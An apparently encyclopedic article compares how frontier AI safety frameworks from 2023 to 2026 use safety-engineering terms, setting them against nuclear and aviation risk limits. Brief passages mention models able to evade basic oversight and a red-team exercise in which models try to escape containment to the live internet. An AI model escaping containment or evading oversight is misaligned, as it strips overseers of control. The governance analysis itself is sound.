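# Safety engineering terms in frontier AI safety frameworks, 2023 to 2025

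## The five terms and the documents that adopted them

Safety engineering is the work of showing, before an accident happens, that a hazardous system such as a reactor or an airliner is safe enough to run. Between 2023 and 2025, AI developers and governments borrowed much of its vocabulary to talk about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The five main terms are risk tolerance, probabilistic risk assessment, defense in depth, red teaming and safety case. In nuclear power, aviation and defense, each term comes with fairly specific obligations, but it is less clear how much of these AI developers and governments adopted along with the terms.

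Many of the borrowed terms appear in frontier safety frameworks, a type of document that did not exist before 2023. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

### How a frontier safety framework works

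METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety framework in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025 and compares the documents. Most of them cover three dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

Google DeepMind's first framework has the simplest layout. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes three steps: identify the abilities that could lead to severe harm, test models for them periodically, and apply a mitigation plan when the test results trigger it. Someone must then decide whether to go ahead.

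The first step produces a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards. To set one, the developer traces how a model could contribute to a harm such as a chemical attack and identifies the minimum abilities the model would need. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering cycle without a human. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

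A threshold of this kind describes the model but not how many people would try to misuse it, how often they would succeed or how many would die, which are the quantities a safety engineer means by risk. Google DeepMind's 2025 wording comes closer. Its biological and chemical threshold refers to additional "expected harm at severe scale", and expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, but the wording gives no number for either.

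It is hard to test whether a model has reached a threshold, because the tests are proxies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. Models also improve between rounds of testing, so developers need a warning before a model reaches the threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for "alert thresholds", set to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Anthropic at first wanted a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger threshold. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company dropped that figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support a precise one.

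There are two kinds of safeguards. Security measures keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training. Deployment measures, such as refusal training, output filters and monitoring, keep users from using the dangerous ability. All twelve frameworks in the comparison have deployment measures and eleven have weight security, but only nine have capability thresholds. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

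Each company decides internally whether to go ahead. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, estimates the residual risk (what remains after safeguards), and makes a recommendation. Leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They need explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on what other developers' models already make possible.

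OpenAI has applied the top level of its framework at least once. On September 1, 2026, it announced that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which brought stronger safeguards. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring required about 20 percent more computing. OpenAI therefore applied the framework while rewriting it, which is defensible after a serious incident but would be strange in reactor licensing.

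Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an example of how hard such thresholds can be to apply. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. If a normal year triples both computing and algorithmic efficiency, the effective gain is ninefold, and a doubled pace would give 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, conceding that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". On November 10, it told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, finds that filing compatible with a document from the day before, in which Anthropic judged that its newest released model had not met the threshold. The two are compatible, because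 the July text counts a doubling that the company observes "or expect[s]". But the policy's strictest review duties apply to individual models that meet the threshold, and the wording does not make clear that a forecast triggers them.

### The five terms in one shutdown system

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society, regulator or organization is willing to bear. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method of listing accident sequences and calculating the probability and consequence of each. Defense in depth means successive layers of protection, designed so that one can fail without causing the others to fail. Red teaming originally meant having a group act as the adversary to test an organization's plans or defenses, though in AI it usually means probing a model for harmful outputs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe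 for a given use in a given environment.

The emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor shows how the five terms are related. When instruments detect a dangerous condition, rods that absorb neutrons drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. Suppose a regulator tolerates one failed shutdown in a million years of operation (all figures in this example are invented). The regulator sets this limit, called the risk tolerance, before anyone does any calculations.

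Analysts then estimate the actual risk. If the plant needs an emergency shutdown once a year, and the rods fail to drop once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of a failed shutdown is 10⁻⁴ a year, which is 100 times the limit. The designers add a second layer, which pumps boron, another neutron absorber, into the cooling water and fails once in 100 attempts. The chance that both layers fail is now 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ a year, which equals the limit.

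That multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If both need a signal from the same sensor, and that sensor misses one emergency in 100,000, the yearly chance of failure becomes roughly 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁵, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. This is eleven times the limit, and better pumps would hardly change it. When one fault disables both layers in this way, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

The calculation so far covers equipment failure but not deliberate sabotage of the shutdown. A red team therefore plays the saboteur and tries to reach the cables, the control logic or the staff. If it succeeds, the analysts add the new accident sequence to their model and the designers repair the layer that failed. Finally, the operator writes the safety case, which the regulator can reject. It is an argument, based on the calculation, the equipment tests and the red team's findings, that this reactor,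 run in this way on this site, stays within the limit.

Each term depends on the ones before it. A safety case needs a risk limit as its target, and developers need a risk calculation to know how many layers of protection are enough. AI developers have mostly adopted the terms one at a time, and they can run a red team or stack up filters without deciding how much risk to tolerate. By late 2026, several of the terms appear together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes newly introduced safety cases, four layers of protection, and a red-teaming exercise in which the company's strongest models try to break out of their own containment and reach the live internet.

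### The documents and their legal force

The first documents came out between July and December 2023, and nearly all were promises or advice. In July, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to test their models with internal and external red teams. Anthropic published the first company framework in September; Anthropic (2026) lists every version since, with dates. In October, the British government issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide to good practice, just before its AI summit at Bletchley Park. Three days later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the only one of these documents with legal force. It instructed federal agencies and led to reporting duties for developers of the largest models. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. OpenAI (2023) released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework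 in December.

At the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. In a progress update, OpenAI (2025) described its Bletchley and Seoul commitments as voluntary. Twelve of the twenty signatories had a published framework at the end of 2025.

| Date | Document | Issuer | Binding? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | Voluntary AI commitments | White House and seven companies | No | Still a promise, meant to last until regulation covers the same ground |
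| Sept. 19, 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 | Anthropic | No | Later versions replaced it |
| Oct. 27, 2023 | *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* | UK government | No | Guidance only |
| Oct. 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | US president | Yes, chiefly on federal agencies | President Trump revoked it on Jan. 20, 2025 |
| Dec. 18, 2023 | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | OpenAI | No | Version 2 replaced it |
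| May 17, 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework, first version | Google DeepMind | No | Later versions replaced it |
| May 21, 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Seoul summit, sixteen companies at first | No | Still a promise |
| March and May 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.1 and 2.2 | Anthropic | No | Version 3.0 replaced them in Feb. 2026 |
| April 2025 | Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI | No | Latest published version; rewrite under way since August 2026 |
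| July 10, 2025 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Commission, with independent experts as drafters | Voluntary to sign; the AI Act behind it binds | In use as a way to show compliance |
| Feb. and Sept. 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 and 3.0 | Google DeepMind | No | Version 3.1 replaced them |
| Sept. 29, 2025 | Senate Bill 53 | State of California | Yes | In force since Jan. 1, 2026 |
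| April 17, 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Google | No | Latest published version |
| July 8, 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Anthropic | No | Latest published version |
| Undated | Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI | Written to meet binding law | In use beside the Preparedness Framework |

Two legal texts of 2025, the EU's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53, tied companies' safety frameworks to legal duties. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and following the Code of Practice is one way to meet them. A company that refuses to sign the code must show compliance some other way. Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's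 failure to follow its own framework.

OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that satisfies both California's SB 53 and the EU Code. It says the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for its approach, including practices that exceed legal requirements. The two documents overlap heavily. For example, the Frontier Governance Framework's second tier for biological and chemical risk repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold almost word for word. Anthropic also uses separate documents, calling its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and dealing with SB 53 in a compliance framework. One critic of this arrangement, Nathan Calvin, called the compliance framework the weaker of the two and complained that it does not bind the company at all on models it uses internally, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The same commentary discusses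 a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law, so SB 53's reach may not be settled.

Voluntary frameworks can change quickly. Anthropic's 2024 policy kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors did. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations on its own, because if a careful developer stops, careless ones may set the pace. It still commits to delaying development in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The new version requires Risk Reports every three to six months instead of fixed lists of controls. In the August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026),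 the argument about misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims.

### Five questions for judging rigor

Judging whether a term has kept its rigor requires a fixed definition of "rigor." The definition below is this reference's own, and no regulator or standards body has endorsed it.

1. Are the system and its operating conditions fixed?
2. Is there a method that another team could repeat?
3. Does someone set the limit beforehand, and is that someone other than the developer?
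4. Does someone independent check?
5. Does failure have a consequence?

The first question has a reasonably good answer for a reactor design, because the plant and the site stay the same. A model keeps changing after its assessment, through further training and the tools that users connect to it. Google repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new abilities that the company believes could undermine its earlier justification. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what the model can do, which amounts to admitting that nobody has precisely defined the system.

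In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests and asked instead for an affirmative argument that a model is far enough from each threshold. It explained that the best tests were changing too often for its board to approve them in advance. This approach may well produce better assessments, but it also makes them harder for a second team to reproduce. Google acknowledges that its own determinations will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

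Both legal texts leave the limit to the developer. Signatories of the EU Code define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe the thresholds they use, but the law itself sets how much harm counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI's legal framework, written to comply with SB 53, classes a single incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies only severity, while a risk threshold also needs a probability.

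External checks are recent and partly optional. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. The reviewing organization must have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. A separate review, held about once a year, covers only whether the company followed its own procedures. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

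Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the risk minimal in every instance and published the list, though no law required it to. It then lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and removed the buffer from the policy. Anthropic could make these changes itself, but a nuclear operator would have to ask its regulator for a longer inspection interval.

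## Risk tolerance: how much risk is accepted, and who decides

In the invented reactor example, the regulator set a limit before any analyst began to calculate. Real regulators took about twenty years to agree on such limits. They argued about what to count, how strict to be and how far to trust the estimates, and AI developers now face the same questions.

### Nuclear limits in the United States

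The American nuclear industry began without a numerical limit on risk. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public, and Congress left the regulator to define the term. In August 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, published a staff history titled *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. According to this history, early regulators imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and worked out an upper bound on the harm to the public, but did not quantify the remaining risk.

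Nuclear engineers proposed limits on accident frequency before they had a good way to calculate it. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested that the acceptable frequency of an accident should depend on how much radioactive iodine it released. In 1973, American regulatory staff suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. The first method for calculating the overall risk of a standard American reactor appeared only in 1975. In 1976, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, proposed the same limit. It defined a serious accident as one with consequences similar to the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner, so its criterion included both parts of a risk threshold, a severity and a probability.

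After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, several groups put forward more detailed limits. In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981), Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, proposed an upper bound on the risk and a much lower target for designers. The upper bound was about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year in a population of a million, which he considered equal to the risks people accept in daily life. The design target was 10⁻⁸. Starr wanted the wide gap because analysts can only estimate a plant's risk. A plant that met the target on paper could be thousands of times more dangerous than calculated and still stay below the upper bound.

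The abstract of Starr's article gives the design target as both a risk of 10⁻⁸ per person and 0.1 deaths a year per million people. These figures differ by a factor of ten, since 0.1 deaths per million is a risk of 10⁻⁷. The NRC history repeats the mismatch. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), which accuses AI developers of stripping safety terms of their meaning, repeats it too. The 0.1 is probably the error, because Starr also described the target as about one-hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. Risk analysts of the time commonly put that risk at around one death per million people a year, and one-hundredth of that is 10⁻⁸.

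Starr expected plant owners to be careful out of self-interest, since an accident that never harmed the public could still destroy a very expensive plant. He thought this financial risk would often constrain them more than any public limit. But he wanted the regulator to set the requirements for equipment that protects the neighbors and not the investment, such as the containment building. The same distinction applies to AI safeguards. Guarding a model's weights against theft protects the developer's property, while blocking questions about pathogens mostly protects other people.

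The advisory committee's 1980 trial proposal was more elaborate than Starr's. Its rules on accident frequency and deaths each set an upper limit, beyond which a plant was unacceptable, and a lower goal. A plant that satisfied these rules would still need further improvements if they cost less than $1 million per delayed cancer death averted, or $5 million per early death averted. The committee also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once.

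The NRC then held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published draft goals for comment in 1982, revised them in 1983 for a two-year trial, and issued the final policy in 1986. The central rule is that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from all other accidents. A parallel rule covers cancer. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* puts the first limit at a yearly risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for people within a mile of the site, which implies a background risk of accidental death of 5 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 2,000, a year.

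Engineers cannot easily design a plant to meet a target death rate among people living nearby, so the NRC added goals for events inside the plant. According to EPRI, these are one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation and one large early release of radioactive material in 100,000 years. *A Re-Look at the US NRC Safety Goals* (Mubayi, 2013) calls the 1986 goals a "de facto risk acceptance criterion", but they have never replaced the ordinary regulations. In 1982, the commission wrote that the numbers should aid professional judgment and that its staff should treat a risk calculation as one factor among several.

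The commission also left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of the 1983 goals because it saw no basis for measuring those risks. Many of the dangers in frontier safety frameworks, such as a terrorist using a model to make a pathogen, are more like sabotage than equipment failure. Nuclear power is therefore a weaker precedent for quantifying the risk of AI misuse than it would seem from the goals alone.

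### Britain's two limits and the space between them

British regulators set an upper and a lower limit on risk and apply a legal test between them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the figures for nuclear plants. A risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 10⁻⁶. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

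The test goes back to a 1949 court case about a death in a coal mine. The court held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The burden of proving this is on the operator, not the regulator.

An example with invented figures shows how the ALARP test differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant that will run for another 30 years, and each has a 10⁻⁵ chance per year of being killed by it. The expected toll is 1,000 × 10⁻⁵ × 30, or 0.3 deaths. A new filter would halve that, preventing 0.15 deaths on average. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the filter is worth £300,000. A filter that cost £1 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the operator would probably still have to install it, because a cost of about three times the benefit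 may well not be grossly disproportionate.

In the British system, cost can therefore justify accepting a risk only when that risk is below the upper limit.

### From an accident record to a single component

Koessler and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration rule that a failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

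The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those accidents were due to the aircraft's own systems rather than causes such as weather or crew error. This gives 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all the systems together. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could bring it down and gave each an equal share, which is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

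The billion-hour limit thus applies to each failure condition, and the aircraft as a whole has a looser limit. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would fly 3 million hours a year in total. In that fleet, one failure condition exactly at the limit would cause a crash about once every 330 years, and a hundred such conditions would cause one about every three years.

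The figure of a hundred conditions was plainly chosen for convenience, but the calculation starts from a real accident record. AI developers have no comparable record for the harms in their frameworks. They could still start, as Starr did, with the risks that people already accept from other sources.

Engineers use safety integrity levels (SILs) to turn a limit on accidents into a requirement for one protective function, such as an automatic shutoff. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four of them. For a function that has to act only rarely, each level allows the following rate of failure:

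| Level | Failures allowed when the function has to act |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every 10 years, and the regulator tolerates a burst once in 20,000 years. The tank's shutoff can then fail at most once in 2,000 attempts, so it has to meet safety integrity level (SIL) 3. The level also determines how strictly the manufacturer must design, test and document the device.

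An AI developer could in principle specify an output filter in this way. It would first need to decide how often it would tolerate the harm the filter is meant to prevent. It would also have to account for attackers who search for a request that gets through, whereas a shutoff valve mostly has to handle random faults and design errors.

### Risk tolerance in AI guidance and law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought the term "risk tolerance" into American AI guidance in January 2023 with its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The framework defines risk tolerance as an organization's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives, and leaves each organization to choose how much risk to accept. It advises developers to stop when a system presents catastrophic risks, until they can manage them, but sets no probability threshold for doing so.

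NIST's definition also changes who bears the risk. The NRC's goals concern people who live near a reactor and have no share in the business, whereas NIST refers to an organization's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. That concept comes from corporate risk management. It suits a bank deciding how many bad loans it can absorb, but it fits a chemical attack poorly, because most of the victims would have no connection to the company.

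Governments and companies came closer to the engineering sense at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". In British practice, an intolerable risk is one that no benefit can justify. But companies could define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards already in place or the context of deployment, so they could keep the promise without estimating a probability.

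The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 has the most developed procedure. Signatories must write down and justify acceptance criteria for each systemic risk. They must apply the criteria with a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessment and in the safeguards, and they can proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. These duties closely resemble those a nuclear regulator imposes, except that the company also chooses the criteria. The company must define its risk tiers by capability and may add risk estimates. As Koessler and colleagues point out, the AI Act calls for measures that account for both the severity and the probability of a risk, so a numerical limit would fit the law's wording well enough.

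### Why a capability threshold is not a risk threshold

Most companies met the Seoul commitment with capability thresholds. An example with invented numbers shows how these differ from risk thresholds. Suppose 50 people a year try to use a model to build a weapon, and one in 100 of them gets past the safeguards. For those who do, the model raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, an increase of 0.0009. The added risk is 50 × 0.01 × 0.0009, or 0.00045 successful attacks a year, which is about one attack in 2,200 years.

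Now suppose a thief publishes the model's weights, so that anyone can remove the safeguards. All 50 people get the model's full help, and the added risk rises to 50 × 0.0009, or 0.045 attacks a year, which is about one attack every 22 years. The model's abilities haven't changed, so it crosses no new capability threshold, but the risk is 100 times higher. If the limit were one added attack in 1,000 years, only the guarded model would be acceptable.

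A capability threshold requires companies to add safeguards but doesn't specify how good the safeguards have to be. In the example, a limit of one attack in 1,000 years allows about one person in 45 to get past them. Without that limit, no one could judge whether a rate of one in 100 is excellent or inadequate.

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI propose using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then trace how a model could lead to harm and estimate which capabilities would push the risk above that limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those capabilities become the capability thresholds, which the company mainly uses for its day-to-day decisions. Training compute serves only as an early filter to pick out models that need a closer look. For example, the EU's AI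 Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

Proponents give several reasons to start from a risk threshold. It can align a company's conduct with public concerns, and it lets the company compare dangers and spend its safety budget where it removes the most risk. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that whatever risk it has found is acceptable when a finished model is waiting for release. And because the threshold limits the risk without prescribing particular safeguards, engineers can replace a safeguard when they find a better one.

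Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform companies' decisions without determining them, at least until risk estimates improve, mainly because the estimates are so unreliable. The NRC took much the same position in 1982. A strict numerical rule would also reward whoever produced the lowest estimate. With general-purpose models, somebody has to weigh the benefits against the harms, because the same model can help both a chemist and a poisoner.

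One weakness of their proposal is that it still depends on the risk estimates they distrust, because nobody can work out which capabilities would push the risk over a limit without estimating the risk. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, the capability threshold will be in the wrong place and will look more reliable than it is. Still, analysts can make the estimate once, publish their reasoning and let outsiders criticize it before a particular release depends on the answer. That seems better than choosing the threshold by intuition.

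### Google DeepMind's rules for accepting risk

Google DeepMind's framework has an explicit section on when a risk is acceptable, which the company rewrote between September 2025 and April 2026. The section was titled "Summary of Risk Acceptance Criteria" in version 3.0 and "Risk Acceptance Determination" in version 3.1. The new title could suggest a retreat from setting standards in advance, because a criterion exists before a decision and a determination is the decision itself. But Google may have changed the title to match the EU code, which has a commitment with almost the same name. Some changes to the section's text suggest a retreat, while others suggest the opposite.

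| | Version 3.0 (Sept. 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Words before the conditions | "if, for example" | "if" |
| Condition for safeguards against misuse | Risk at an "appropriate level proportionate to the risk" | Residual risk at an "acceptable level" |
| Harm that is significant but not severe | No separate tier | Covered by new Tracked Capability Levels |
| Misalignment (a model acting against human control) | No acceptance criteria; the approach was exploratory | Acceptance conditions for models able to evade basic oversight |
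| Other companies' models count in the assessment | Yes | Yes |
| "balancing safety with innovation" | Yes | Yes |

Dropping "for example" tightens the rules. In version 3.0 the listed conditions were only examples, so the company could have accepted a risk on grounds it had never published. The lower tier and the conditions for misalignment also extend the rules to cases the older text left out.

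Google's central test for acceptable risk remains circular. In version 3.0 of its framework, a model's risk was acceptable if safeguards had reduced it to an appropriate level, judged partly by whether they had reduced it to an acceptable level. Version 3.1 replaced that criterion with the effectiveness of the safeguards. But residual risk is still acceptable when Google assesses that it has reached an acceptable level, which the framework does not quantify. Google's internal governance function decides. The framework recommends a security standard for model weights, but Google can set it aside if it "otherwise" finds its security adequate or concludes that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

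Both versions of Google's framework contain a note saying that safeguards should be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Proportionality is an accepted principle in safety engineering, and the British ALARP rule ("as low as reasonably practicable") depends on it. But ALARP also sets an upper limit on risk that applies regardless of cost, and below that limit it requires safety measures unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove. Google's note has neither feature. It might lead to the same decisions in practice, but an outsider could not tell from the text.

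### Marginal risk

Google's assessment also considers marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. The company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. This is a good argument because withholding a model does not make anyone safer if the same help is available elsewhere, and it may deprive people of a product with better safeguards.

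Acceptable risk is difficult to judge against a baseline that can move. Google defines its critical capability levels for misuse by comparison with a world without generative AI, which is a fixed baseline. But when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, it can compare its model with whatever competitors have already released. If each developer in turn considers a 10 percent increase over the existing risk negligible, then after ten such releases the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start, even though no single decision looked reckless.

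The NRC's goals are also comparative, so comparison alone is not the problem. They measure reactor accidents against other accidents, and the risks of nuclear power against those of other ways to generate electricity. But AI developers raise their own baseline, since each release becomes part of what the next company compares itself with, whereas a worse reactor would not raise the death rate from car crashes and falls. A company could avoid this by setting a limit on the total risk from all available models and counting its own share against it, much as aviation regulators divided one allowance among a hundred failure conditions. It would need to cooperate with its competitors to divide the limit, or a regulator would have to divide it for them.

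### How company frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the fullest test of the frameworks against the standards of older industries. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. For each company and criterion, it includes the score, supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

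The criteria come from a risk management framework that Campos and colleagues proposed earlier in 2025, based on practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Under the framework, a company states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm, then translates this into pairs of measurable indicators. One indicator measures the danger, for example by a score on a test of biological knowledge, and the other measures how well the safeguards work. When the danger indicator reaches a set value, the safeguard indicator must reach a matching value, or the company pauses. The safeguard indicator serves roughly the same purpose as a safety integrity level, since it specifies how well the safeguards must perform to keep the remaining risk within the tolerance.

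Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best of each |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
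| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Risk tolerance belongs to the last of these areas, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining it. The usual fault was using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company with weak governance can copy a much better competitor, but none of the twelve defines risk tolerance well enough to serve as a model.

Stelling and colleagues argue that the omission matters even if a company's safeguards are strong. A company that states no risk tolerance still accepts whatever risk its safeguards leave, and outsiders cannot easily examine that level of risk. A stated tolerance would also make it obvious when a company relaxed its standards. The researchers found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification, and they share the worry that standards could fall across the industry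 if companies compare their risk with that of competitors.

The frameworks were also often unclear about who had the final say or a veto over a release. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

The evaluators who gave these scores are at SaferAI, and one of them, Siméon Campos, is the lead author of the framework behind the criteria, so the same group designed the criteria and did the scoring. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, that they checked whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that a company may do more than it writes down. They also think low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic and Google have since replaced the versions that were current in December 2025, so the rankings are out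 of date. The finding on risk tolerance probably still holds for Google, whose current text has no numerical limit.

### Who should choose the limit

Khlaaf and Myers West use Starr's work to argue that AI companies have taken over the decision of whether to accept a risk, which is not theirs to make. In a 1976 article with Richard Rudman and Chris Whipple, Starr distinguished the scientific work of estimating a risk from the public question of whether to accept it. As Khlaaf and Myers West describe his view, a technologist's role in a democracy ends after quantifying the risk. Elected representatives and regulators then decide whether to accept it, taking account of public attitudes, and a society that leaves this decision to its experts acts like an autocracy.

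Starr worked for an industry body when he proposed limits for nuclear plants, and he expected the owners' financial interest to do much to keep the plants safe. But he published his numbers as a proposal, and the NRC made the decision after workshops and public comment. An AI company that writes its own threshold, tests its own model and then approves the release combines roles that nuclear regulation kept apart, even if all its judgments are sound.

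The companies reply that the science cannot yet support numbers. Google writes in both versions that the science of AI risk assessment "is still developing". This is a fair description of the field, and Koessler and colleagues agree that current estimates are highly unreliable. For this reason, a company should not release a model merely because its calculated risk is below a limit.

The difficulty of measuring risk is a weaker reason for having no limit, because a company can decide how much risk to tolerate before it can measure that risk. American regulatory staff proposed a one-in-a-million limit in 1973, two years before a method existed for checking a reactor against it. When the advisory committee recommended numerical goals in 1979, it accepted that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but it still wanted the goals as a yardstick for that judgment.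 A company that set a limit of "no more than one added mass-casualty attack in 1,000 years" would have to explain why it believed its safeguards were good enough, even if the explanation relied more on argument than on calculation.

The reply is stronger for deliberate misuse, since the NRC itself declined to set numerical goals for sabotage. A limit on harm could still guide the choice of safeguards against misuse, but any accompanying calculation is unlikely to be trustworthy.

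Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds, but argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set them. Whoever sets the thresholds must decide how to weigh benefits against harms, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when risk estimates are poor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission dealt with disagreements over similar questions by publishing provisional numbers and trying them out for two years.

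## Probabilistic risk assessment: calculating how likely an accident is

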